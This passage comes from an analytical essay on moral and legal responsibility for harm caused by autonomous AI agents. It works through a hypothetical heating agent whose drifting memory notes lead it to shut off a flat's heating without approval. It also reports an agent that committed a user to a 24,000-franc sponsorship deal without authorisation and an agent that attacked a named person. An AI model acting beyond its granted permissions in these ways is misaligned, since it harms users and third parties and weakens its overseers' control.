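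As a theory of blame, however, faultless responsibility ignores what people knew and could have done. It would hold a manager who checked the agent's memory every morning as responsible as one who never opened it. It is more useful for deciding who has to help repair the system. The developer could reasonably be required to train models to write more careful summaries, the vendor to fix how permissions are stored, and the manager to check the notes.

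### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

On day 52, the manager did nothing. If the manager is to blame for the flood, it must be because of something that happened earlier. Philosophers call it "tracing" when blame for an outcome is grounded in an earlier free choice. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame for the crash because of the choice to drink before driving. Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen, when making the choice, roughly where it might lead.

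Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that this condition often fails. In one example, a teenager called Jeff deliberately becomes a jerk because it seems to make boys more popular. Years later, as a manager, he has to lay off some employees and does it cruelly without noticing, because rudeness now comes naturally to him. Most people would blame Jeff, but he could not have foreseen the layoffs at fifteen, so tracing doesn't seem to explain why he is to blame. Vargas took such cases to show that either people are responsible for less than they think, or tracing explains less than philosophers had assumed.

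In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that Vargas had described the outcome too precisely. The young Jeff could not foresee those layoffs at that company, but they thought it was enough that he could foresee treating some people badly as a result of becoming a jerk.

The reply is convincing for Jeff, but it needs a limit, because almost any outcome is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. Anyone who gives work to an agent can foresee that it will do something wrong at some point. If that were enough, users would be to blame for everything their agents did. Jeff's case is different because his original choice was already bad. Tracing can justify blame for a later harm only if the first choice was itself faulty.

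People who cause slow harm often lack a crucial fact when the harm occurs. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor did not know about the danger, but would have learned of it by reading a recent issue of a medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read it a "benighting act", because it left the doctor in the dark.

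The doctor is to blame for not keeping up with the journal. It is less clear whether the doctor is also to blame for the injury. Another doctor may have skipped the same issue but never treated a premature baby. The two were equally careless, but only the first harmed anyone. Someone who thinks luck should not affect blame will blame them equally and say the injury only made the first doctor's carelessness visible.

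### Days 9, 34 and 41

Nobody in the heating case foresaw the flood. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible in such cases. Under tracing, the answer depends on what each party could have foreseen at the time, which differs across the three dates.

The permission the manager gave on day 9, for small thermostat changes, was narrow and saved everybody time. The manager could have foreseen that the agent might sometimes set a flat a degree too cold, but that is a different kind of harm from a burst pipe. A vaguer description, such as "the agent might exceed its permission", would fit any instruction to any agent. Giving the permission was also reasonable, so the manager was not at fault on day 9. That decision therefore doesn't make the manager to blame for the flood, even though the flood might never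 have happened without it.

Day 34 is harder to judge. If the manager read the line about an unapproved shut-off, they could have foreseen something much closer to what happened. The agent had turned off a flat's heating without asking, it might do so again, and any building manager knows that frost can burst pipes. Asking the agent why it had not sought approval would have taken a minute and might have revealed the broad note. But the shut-off did no harm and arguably broke no rule. Letting the line pass was a small fault, and the manager deserves some blame for it, though less than the size of the loss suggests. People could easily blame the manager too much simply for being the nearest human, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

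If the manager never opened the report, the case is closer to Smith's doctor. Reading a short weekly report is part of supervising an agent, so skipping it without a good reason was careless. If the manager had skipped a different week's report, they would have been just as careless, but nobody would have known. A manager who received forty pages a week, with the shut-off mentioned on page 31, could fairly pass some of the blame to whoever designed the report.

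Tracing is hardly needed on day 41, because the vendor already had the relevant knowledge when it postponed the fix. It did not know which building would suffer, but it knew about the fault that caused the harm, which is much more specific foresight than Fischer and Tognazzini required of Jeff. The vendor's best excuse would be that a hurried fix might have caused worse problems, since eleven days is not long to test a change to software that controls heating. That would excuse the delay, but not keeping quiet about the fault. If the vendor also failed to warn its customers, or to make its agents ask again before turning off any heating in winter, it is more to blame than the manager.

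"The vendor" is also many people. An engineer may have reported the fault, a product manager may have postponed the fix, and an executive may have set the deadline that made postponing attractive. Thompson's tests apply to each of them. The engineer who reported the problem and argued for a warning is probably not to blame, but the person who postponed the fix knowing what it was for probably is. If the report never reached anyone who could act on it, whoever set up the company's reporting may be to blame for their not knowing.

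Tracing is least informative about the developer. The developer trained the model that wrote the careless summary, but the case includes no moment when it knew or should have known about that weakness. If its own tests had shown the model dropping words like "small" from permissions, the developer would be in much the same position as the vendor on day 41.

### Is the agent to blame?

Some writers would hold the agent itself partly responsible. Christian List, whom Danaher cites, compares some AI systems to group agents such as companies, which people already treat as responsible. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view through promise theory, which analyses systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that no part can make promises on behalf of another, so whoever receives a request or an output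 is responsible for what they do with it. The agent software does not have to act on the text the model returns, so it is responsible if it does.

This excuses fewer people than it might seem to. Burgess still gives the owner "ultimate responsibility" for an agent and the end user final responsibility for choosing to use it. In the heating case, the software that acted on the model's output is the vendor's product, so the vendor could just as well be responsible for that step.

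*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) sets aside whether AI is conscious and asks which obligations it would be useful to give it. The paper points to maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or stop its software. The proposal is mainly meant for agents whose owners are dead or can't be identified. It fits the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, whose operator remained anonymous, better than the heating agent, which has no money and whose manager and vendor are easy to find.

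But seizing a ship does not mean blaming it. Matthias, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, describes a responsible person as someone who can explain their intentions and beliefs or who is a proper target of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. An agent can produce an explanation, but resentment seems out of place if nothing in the agent can feel it or care about it. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, has argued that a machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. That argument would be weaker if AI systems could suffer, which is still uncertain.

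It is also unclear exactly what would be blamed. The heating agent's model may be the same one that thousands of other customers use, and its memory is a file. Deleting the five notes would probably make the agent ask for permission again, but that would be more like repairing the agent than punishing it.

Even if the agent deserved blame, the people involved would not deserve less. Two burglars who rob a house together are each fully to blame for the robbery. Similarly, any judgment about the agent on day 52 would not change how careful the vendor's decision was on day 41.

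## Which of the many steps caused the harm?

To hold the vendor liable for the flood, the tenant must show both that the vendor was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. The same goes for a negligence claim against the manager or the developer. Causation is usually easy to show when there was a single careless act, but here there were 52 days of remarks, notes, reports and delays, so each party can argue that the flood would have happened even without its own carelessness.

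### The but-for test

Courts normally start with the but-for test. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of American injury law that many courts follow, careless conduct counts as a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, breaks the test into steps:

1. Identify the injury.
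2. Identify the careless conduct.
3. Imagine the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to make it careful, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the injury would probably still have happened.

"Probably" means a likelihood above 50%, and the person suing normally has to prove the point. In Robertson's example, a man hurts himself with a product and sues the maker for not warning him properly. If he admits that he would not have read a warning, he will probably lose.

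If the tenant complains that the vendor should have warned its customers on day 41, the vendor could likewise reply that a manager who did not react to a weekly report would not have reacted to a warning either. The tenant would also have difficulty blaming the postponed fix, because the five notes were already in the agent's memory by day 20. A fix that only stopped agents from writing new over-broad notes would not have saved the flat. The tenant would have to show that a careful vendor would also have cleaned up old notes, or made its agents ask again before any shut-off, and could have done so in eleven days.

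The outcome for the manager depends on what the court thinks a careful manager would have done after the report on day 34. A careful manager might have found and deleted the note "no confirmation needed for heating changes", which would have left four similar notes in place. Or they might have told the agent never to turn off a flat's heating without asking. Both responses are reasonable, but perhaps only the second would have prevented the flood.

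### Why the test fails when causes pile up

Suppose any two of the five notes are enough to make the agent shut off the heating without asking. Without any one of them, four remain and the flood still happens, so no single note passes the but-for test, although the notes together caused the shut-off.

This matters less than it seems in the heating case, because legal responsibility depends on people's conduct, not on individual notes. All five notes came from one remark by the manager and one vendor's software. If the software had stored the remark accurately, all five would have been different. But some agents have a memory that a whole team can add to. If five people had each written one of the notes, each could truthfully say that the flood would have happened without their note.

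Under Section 27 of the Restatement, when several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, traces the rule to *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, a 1920 case in which sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have done all the damage on its own, but the court still treated the railway company as a cause.

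One note alone would not have been enough to cause the harm, so the wording of section 27 does not quite cover this case. The Restatement's commentary extends the rule to such cases with the example of three people who separately lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, where any two of them would have pushed it over. The same reasoning applies to the five notes.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule should still apply when the other cause is innocent. Kohn gives the example of a nursing home resident who catches COVID-19 after exposure to staff without proper protective equipment and to another resident who could not understand the danger. If an innocent second cause defeats the claim, the home can escape liability by pointing to the other resident. The same could happen with an agent's memory, which usually mixes careless notes with sensible ones. According to Sebok in *Damages*,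 a later part of the Restatement makes both parties liable for all or part of the loss when two wrongful causes coincide, and treats innocent causes separately.

American courts once avoided such problems by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The newer Restatement dropped that test. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts followed the Restatement, deciding that the but-for test suits most cases, even those with several alleged causes. A plaintiff who sues over an agent in Massachusetts would therefore probably have to meet the but-for test, unless the causes were together more than enough to produce the harm.

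### Material contribution and material risk

English and Scottish law has another way to establish causation without the but-for test. In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from breathing silica dust. His employer was to blame for only some of the dust. An e-lawresources summary of the case calls this the "guilty" dust and the rest the "innocent" dust. Wardlaw could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the guilty dust. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that he only had to show that the guilty dust had contributed materially to his disease, meaning more than negligibly.

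A judge in *McGhee v National Coal Board* later pointed out that the dust the employer was at fault for did not have to be enough to cause the disease on its own. In a case about a hospital's delay in treating a patient, the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories, accepted that successive events can each contribute materially to an outcome, according to Counsel's *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board*. That reasoning fits harm caused by an agent whose notes accumulate over days.

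*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) went further. Several employers had wrongly exposed workers to asbestos at different times, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. No one could prove scientifically whose asbestos had caused the disease. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims, refusing to start "distorting the law to accommodate the exigencies of a very hard case" (quoted by the law firm CMS in *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development*). The House of Lords allowed the claims against employers who had materially increased the risk. Lord Hoffmann restated the decision in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), and Parliament later passed a statute on the subject.

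The tenant should not count on *Fairchild*. In a later case, Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court described it as a special rule that the House of Lords had created because of the disease's unusual features. The rule is also less needed here, because nobody can tell which employer's fibres started a worker's cancer, but an investigator may be able to rerun the agent without some of its notes.

In the United States, section 28 of the Restatement gives plaintiffs narrower help. If the plaintiff sues everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk, and proves that at least one of them caused the harm but cannot reasonably be expected to prove which, the defendants have to prove that they did not cause it. The tenant could use this rule only if the manager, the vendor and any other defendant had all been careless.

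### Harm that grows and harm that arrives at once

Pneumoconiosis gets worse as a worker breathes more dust. Each exposure adds some damage, so a court can at least ask how much each employer added. The Court of Appeal took this approach to asbestosis, which also worsens with exposure, in *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (Hull) Ltd* (2000). Mesothelioma is different because more asbestos makes it more likely but not more severe.

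Other harms appear only past a threshold. A shelf may hold nine boxes and collapse under the tenth. The tenth box was only part of the cause, because it would have been harmless on an empty shelf.

The drift in the heating case resembles this second type. One note would have changed nothing, two were enough to cause the harm, and the other three did not add to the water damage. The threshold is less sharp in real agents because they choose their next step partly at random. In the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the risk of a violation rose gradually as memory filled, although each violation either happened or did not. An agent with a long memory is therefore like a worker exposed to asbestos, in that the risk builds up slowly but the loss happens all at once.

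Some agents cause harm that grows over time. If an agent overcharges a tenant by €5 a week because of a wrong note, the loss after 20 weeks is €100, and someone who learns of the mistake in week 15 and does nothing has added about €25. The €40,000 in the heating case can't be split by date this way.

In a Restatement example, a laboratory worker falls ill after exposure to toxic chemicals in two companies' solvents. Neither chemical raises her risk enough to support a finding that it caused the illness, but the two together do. Both manufacturers can be liable. By the same reasoning, if two vendors' agents write to a shared memory, both vendors might be causes of a loss that neither agent's notes would probably have produced alone.

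### When a later act breaks the chain

A factual cause can still be too remote for liability. The manager's parents are a but-for cause of the flood, because without them the manager would not exist. Courts exclude such causes by also requiring a proximate cause. *Negligence: Causation*, a chapter in a CALI law textbook, explains that factual cause is a descriptive question, while proximate cause is a normative one. The Restatement uses the term "scope of liability" instead, because the question is which consequences a careless person should be liable for.

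A common test is whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Burst pipes are the obvious risk of turning off the heating in winter. If a burglar had instead noticed the cold, dark flat and stolen the tenant's belongings, the tenant would have a much weaker claim over the theft.

A later act can also break the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm. It usually does if it was deliberate or extraordinary, but not if the earlier party should have expected it. The agent's decision on day 52 would hardly break the chain from the vendor's fault, because that fault made unauthorised changes more likely. The manager's failure to react on day 34 probably would not either, since any vendor should expect busy customers to miss a line in a report. It also came a week before the vendor decided to postpone the fix, so it could not break a chain that began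 with that decision.

The vendor would have a better argument if the manager had opened the memory file, understood that the agent would shut off heating without asking, and left the notes there to save fuel. A court might then treat the manager's decision to adopt the broad permission as the real cause.

Burgess holds that whoever accepts an input is responsible for acting on it, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. This view would give more weight to later choices in the session. But the law does not generally release whoever supplied the input, and if both parties were careless, both can be liable.

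### How much did each note contribute?

The but-for test gives only yes or no. In the computer science paper *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a score between 0 and 1 instead. They start from a definition of causation that lets an event count as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other changes to the situation. The degree of responsibility is:

- 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this cause becomes decisive

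An event that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each vote scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each vote scores 1/6.

In the heating case, a note becomes decisive when exactly one other note remains, because the agent then has two notes with it and only one without it. This requires removing three of the other four notes, so k is 3 and each note scores 1/4. The five scores add up to 5/4, so they are not shares of the loss. A court that treated them as shares would award €50,000 for belongings worth €40,000.

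The score measures how close each cause came to being decisive. It may also help predict what jurors will think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado on how people assign responsibility within groups. A version of the score predicted participants' judgments better than two rival models did.

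Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern accept that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know. Their definition also leaves out intentions and alternatives, so it is much narrower than moral blame.

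The score depends on what counts as one cause. If the vendor's faulty software wrote all five notes, correcting the software is a single change that prevents the flood, so the software scores 1. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) examines ways to extend the measure from events to the agents behind them, which is closer to what a court needs.

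The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives shares that always add up to the total. The calculation here considers every possible order of adding the five notes one by one. In each order, the note added second gets all the credit because it makes the agent shut off the heating. Each note comes second in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each gets 1/5 of the credit.

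The two measures can differ even more when the causes are unequal. Suppose that the summary "no confirmation needed for heating changes" is enough by itself, while the other notes still work only in pairs. The results would be:

| Note | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Each of the other four | 1/4 | 3/20 |
| Total | 5/4 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility is the same for all five, because each is still three changes away from being decisive. The Shapley value better reflects that the summary is more dangerous. But it measures only causal influence, and most legal rules for dividing a loss also consider fault.

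### Replaying the session

Both measures assume that somebody knows how many notes it takes to cause a shut-off. An investigator could find out by replaying the session. This means restoring the agent to its state just before the shut-off, changing its memory, and letting it continue in a simulated building. Because the agent chooses partly at random, the investigator would repeat each version many times. The following counts are invented:

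| Memory | Shut-offs in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 62 |
| One note removed | 61 |
| No memory | 2 |

The share of shut-offs attributable to memory is:

- (62 − 2) ÷ 62 ≈ 97%

The reasoning is that 2 of the 62 shut-offs would have happened anyway. If memory also prevented some shut-offs, fewer than 2 of the 62 would have happened anyway, and the true share due to memory would be slightly higher. The same calculation for a single note gives (62 − 61) ÷ 62, or less than 2%. Removing notes one at a time would make each look almost irrelevant, so the investigator also has to remove them in groups.

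Courts already accept similar reasoning about toxic substances. According to the Restatement, they have generally let a jury decide whether a substance caused a particular person's disease if exposed people get the disease more than twice as often as others. Above that level, the exposure accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people. In the replays, memory makes a shut-off 31 times as likely. The Restatement also mentions evidence from ending a patient's exposure to a substance and then exposing them again. An investigator could run a similar test by deleting the notes and putting them back.

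A hundred replays leave some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the true shut-off rate is about 52% to 71% with full memory and 1% to 7% without it. Even with the least favourable figures, 52% and 7%, memory would account for 87% of the shut-offs. The difference between 62 and 61, however, could easily be chance.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides open-source software for this kind of test. The software can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, switch to another model or let the agent decide again. It reports results with uncertainty ranges and estimates Shapley values, which help when two steps cause a failure only in combination. In a simulated test where two steps shared the responsibility, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about 0. Shah tested it only on such artificial cases, where the right answer was known.

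Letting the agent decide again shows whether it could have decided otherwise, while editing its notes shows why it was so likely to decide as it did. When an early step is replayed, all the later ones are rerun as well, and this alone can make the early step look important. Shah's program therefore picks out the last step at which a new decision would still have made a difference. In the heating case, that would probably be the decision on day 52, since the agent leaves the heating on in 38 of 100 replays.

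### What a replay can't show

The law's but-for test changes only what was careless. Running the agent with no memory removes the faulty notes, but it also removes the manager's sensible permission for small changes and everything else the agent had learned. A better replay would replace "heating changes" with "small thermostat changes" and leave the rest alone. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a method like this, in which a language model removes the harmful part of one memory but keeps its harmless facts. Since it changes one memory at a time, it could still miss a fault that four other notes repeat.

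A more technical problem is that randomness can make a restored copy of a session differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran a simulated task with tools that failed at random and a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved the task at 24 points, restored each saved state five times, and compared the copies with the original run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and at 20 points when it was 20%.

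The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The task ended the same way every time, so the differences might not matter to a court that only needs to know whether the heating went off. Nobody has measured how much they matter when a language model makes the decisions. Still, the experiment shows that an expert can't prove a replay accurate by running it five times and getting the same answer.

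Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run before they draw conclusions from an edited one. Exact matches may be impossible for models that run on a developer's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs even at settings meant to prevent this. An investigator would then have to compare rates over many runs, as in the invented table.

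Replay also requires the same model. If the developer has retired it by the time of the trial, a newer model may react differently to the same notes. A vendor could reduce this problem by running the replays soon after the accident, but the tenant would then have to trust the vendor's experiment.

The agent's surroundings change as well. A replay of day 52 needs that day's weather forecast, fuel prices and tenant calendar. It also needs a simulated boiler, because using the real one could freeze another flat. Shah's software does not handle real tools with side effects. A replay that starts on day 52 also leaves out the effects the notes had before then. If the notes had been accurate from day 20, the agent might have asked for approval on day 34, and the manager might have started watching it more closely. Testing that would mean starting the replay on day 20 and guessing what the manager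 would have done.

### Can an AI system find the faulty step?

An investigator can't replay every step of a 52-day log, so it would help if a language model could read the log and suggest where things went wrong. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of it called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which three experts spent about 84 hours labelling. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for finding the exact step.

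Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave them part of the same test in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On short logs averaging 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of cases. On longer logs averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score for the exact step, at 39%. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a sample of only 28, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the exact step would be a single log.

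Zheng and colleagues also trained simple programs to locate the faulty step from the internal activity of small open models. These programs were often more accurate than the models' own answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, accuracy on the short logs rose from 14% with the best prompt to 48%. The researchers conclude that the models' internal activity contains information that their answers leave out. Part of the improvement may have come from training, though, because the programs were trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was not.

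The original error is still hard to find in long logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the original error. Its best method summarises the log in sections, picks out suspicious steps, and then checks the original text to see whether each error was new or came from an earlier instruction. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs. It found the responsible role, such as planner or checker, in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always guessing the most common role for each type of task. With Kimi K3, it found the exact step in 31.5% of a smaller set of 200 runs.

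The question is hard partly because researchers define the faulty step differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the heating case, correcting one note would leave four others, so the faulty step might be the shut-off itself, unless the later notes were copies of the first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. That would be later still, when turning the heating back on could no longer save the pipes. The vendor's decision on day 41 would not qualify under either definition, because it does not appear in the agent's log.

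Researchers can avoid disputes over which step caused a failure by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection called Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the runs average fewer than 8 steps. Because each run has only one planted error, the collection would not include a case where five notes cause harm only in combination.

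People also find this hard. When two annotators for *LongRCA Bench* labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart, even though they had the whole log and knew that the task had failed. Two experts in a trial over the heating case could disagree just as widely, so a judge would have good reason to ask each for a replay that tests their answer.

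## Was the agent still doing what it was authorised to do?

A replay might show that the agent's notes caused the shut-off, but it can't show whether the agent was still doing the manager's work at the time. If it was, the manager might be liable for the flood, as an employer can be for what a caretaker does. If it wasn't, the loss might fall on the company that supplied the agent. Courts have centuries of experience with this question, but only in cases about human workers.

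### The rules for human agents

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American agency law, the relationship begins when both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control.

Agents have actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. A human caretaker told that small thermostat changes need no approval could reasonably think this covers turning a radiator down by two degrees, but not turning off a flat's heating in a frost. Actual authority can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it, if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. This matters in long sessions because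 a note of a permission rarely includes the circumstances in which the user gave it.

Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that an agent has authority. If a firm lets a clerk sign its orders for years and then privately tells the clerk to stop, a supplier who hasn't heard about the change can usually hold the firm to the next order. The tenant can't use this rule, because they never dealt with the heating agent.

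For accidents, the more important rule is vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under an older version of the Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, scope depends on whether the act was the kind of thing the employee was hired to do, whether it happened at roughly the authorised time and place, and whether the employee meant it at least partly to serve the employer. Under the newer version, an act is outside the scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, a case about careless driving on a work trip, the Arizona Supreme Court also considered whether the employer controlled the conduct or had the right to.

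Lawyers call a small departure from the job a "detour" and a large one a "frolic". An employer is still liable if a delivery driver crashes on a detour, such as going two streets out of the way for coffee, but usually not if the driver crashes on a frolic, such as taking the van to the seaside for the weekend. Disobedience alone does not make a frolic, because a driver who speeds against orders is still delivering parcels.

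Vicarious liability generally covers employees but not independent contractors. The main test is whether the person who hires the worker controls how the work is done, or has the right to. Someone who hires a firm to paint a hallway chooses the result but leaves the methods to the firm, so they are generally not liable if a painter drops a ladder on a neighbour.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. The act then counts as authorised from the start, provided the principal knew the important facts. If the manager had answered the day 34 report with "good, that saves fuel", they would probably have ratified the shut-off in the empty flat. That reply would not have ratified the shut-off on day 52, which had not happened yet.

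### Why software fits only by analogy

These rules assume that the agent is a person who can consent to act for somebody. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The commentary takes this position only for the present, and some scholars already reject it. Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents cause, but does not argue that courts should apply it to them directly.

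English law seems to leave even less room. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability UKJT publishes its final statement*, the taskforce also concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because vicarious liability requires another legal person to be liable first. So an English tenant would have to show that the manager had broken a duty of their own.

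Kolt finds the analogy most useful for describing what goes wrong. Agents tend to know more than their principals, and instructions always leave gaps. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying what it may sell or how. A human agent would have to work out what the principal reasonably wanted, and sometimes ask. Human agents must also tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know. A caretaker who had come to believe that heating changes no longer needed approval would therefore have had to tell the manager so before changing the heating in an occupied flat.

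The analogy works less well for remedies. Principals control human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Bonuses and fines don't by default influence an AI agent, and supervising one is expensive if it works quickly and never stops. A developer could perhaps train agents to value having their own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt cites, objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence rather than disloyalty. The heating agent is an example, because it had nothing to gain from a cold flat.

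Oliver also warns of a perverse incentive: because a principal's liability for an agent depends on control, people who use AI could avoid liability by not controlling it. A manager who set careful rules about approvals would be more exposed to liability than one who simply told the agent to do the task. Kolt suggests asking instead who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

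The law has sometimes made one person pay for the acts of an agent that had no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that under Roman law an enslaved person, though not a legal person, could trade with a fund provided by the master. The master was fully liable for deals he had directly ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for deals that merely related to managing it. A spending limit on an AI agent could work similarly for contracts. Such a limit would not help the tenant, whose €40,000 loss is unrelated to how much the agent could spend.

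### Yao's framework

Yao turns these analogies into a test that a court could apply to an interaction log. The test starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which people act together when their plans fit together and each adjusts to what the other does. In Yao's view, AI agents only imitate this, but users rely on the imitation and check less. Yao therefore argues that a court should look for the point where the agent's steps stopped fitting the user's plan.

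The framework has three types of interaction, one of which comes in two forms:

| Type | What happens | Rule borrowed from human cases | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls every step | None needed; ordinary product law applies | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning: the agent acts | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or vendor, if the product allowed dangerous means; the user, if they controlled or knowingly approved those means |
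| Collaborative planning: the human acts | The agent advises and the user carries out the advice | Professional negligence and misleading advice | The user, if they ignored clear warnings to check; the developer, if the product hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues a goal the user never accepted | Frolic and detour | The developer, under strict product liability |

One incident can pass through several types, so Yao classifies the harmful step rather than the whole session. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, began with a lawful job its operator had given it and moved towards autonomous drift when it wrote the attack. The court asks four questions about the step:

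1. Does the log contain an overall goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to a third party?

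If the step served the user's goal but nobody had authorised it, it is an unauthorised means, and the contractor rule applies. If no such chain exists, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim it had never put to the user, the agent has substituted a goal. Yao treats this as a frolic, so the user's vicarious liability ends and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing an agent that could abandon the user's plan without checking. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked first, not which type the step is.

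Yao's main example of an unauthorised means comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal on his behalf for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

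The sponsorship was a way of getting into Davos, so the agent was still pursuing Heyneman's goal. On Yao's analysis, the developer or vendor may be liable if the product let the agent commit money without a spending limit or asking for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly let it make contracts without restriction. This analysis divides responsibility between Heyneman and the AI company. Whether the organisers could have enforced the deal is closer to a question of apparent authority, and would depend on what Heyneman himself had done to make them think the agent could spend his money.

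Yao also proposes a standard of care for companies that build agents, the "Reasonable Agent" standard. It has four requirements:

- Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for confirmation.
- When the agent gives advice that people may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks and at risky moments, the product checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
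- The company that controls the logging keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

A user may loosen the first requirement by choosing an autonomous mode, but the waiver must be informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. The manager's remark on day 9 was a valid waiver for small thermostat changes but not for shutting off the heating. If the agent had asked again before turning off a flat's heating in winter, the flood would probably not have happened. Yao admits that users may get into the habit of clicking through confirmations, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

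### Unauthorised means or a new goal?

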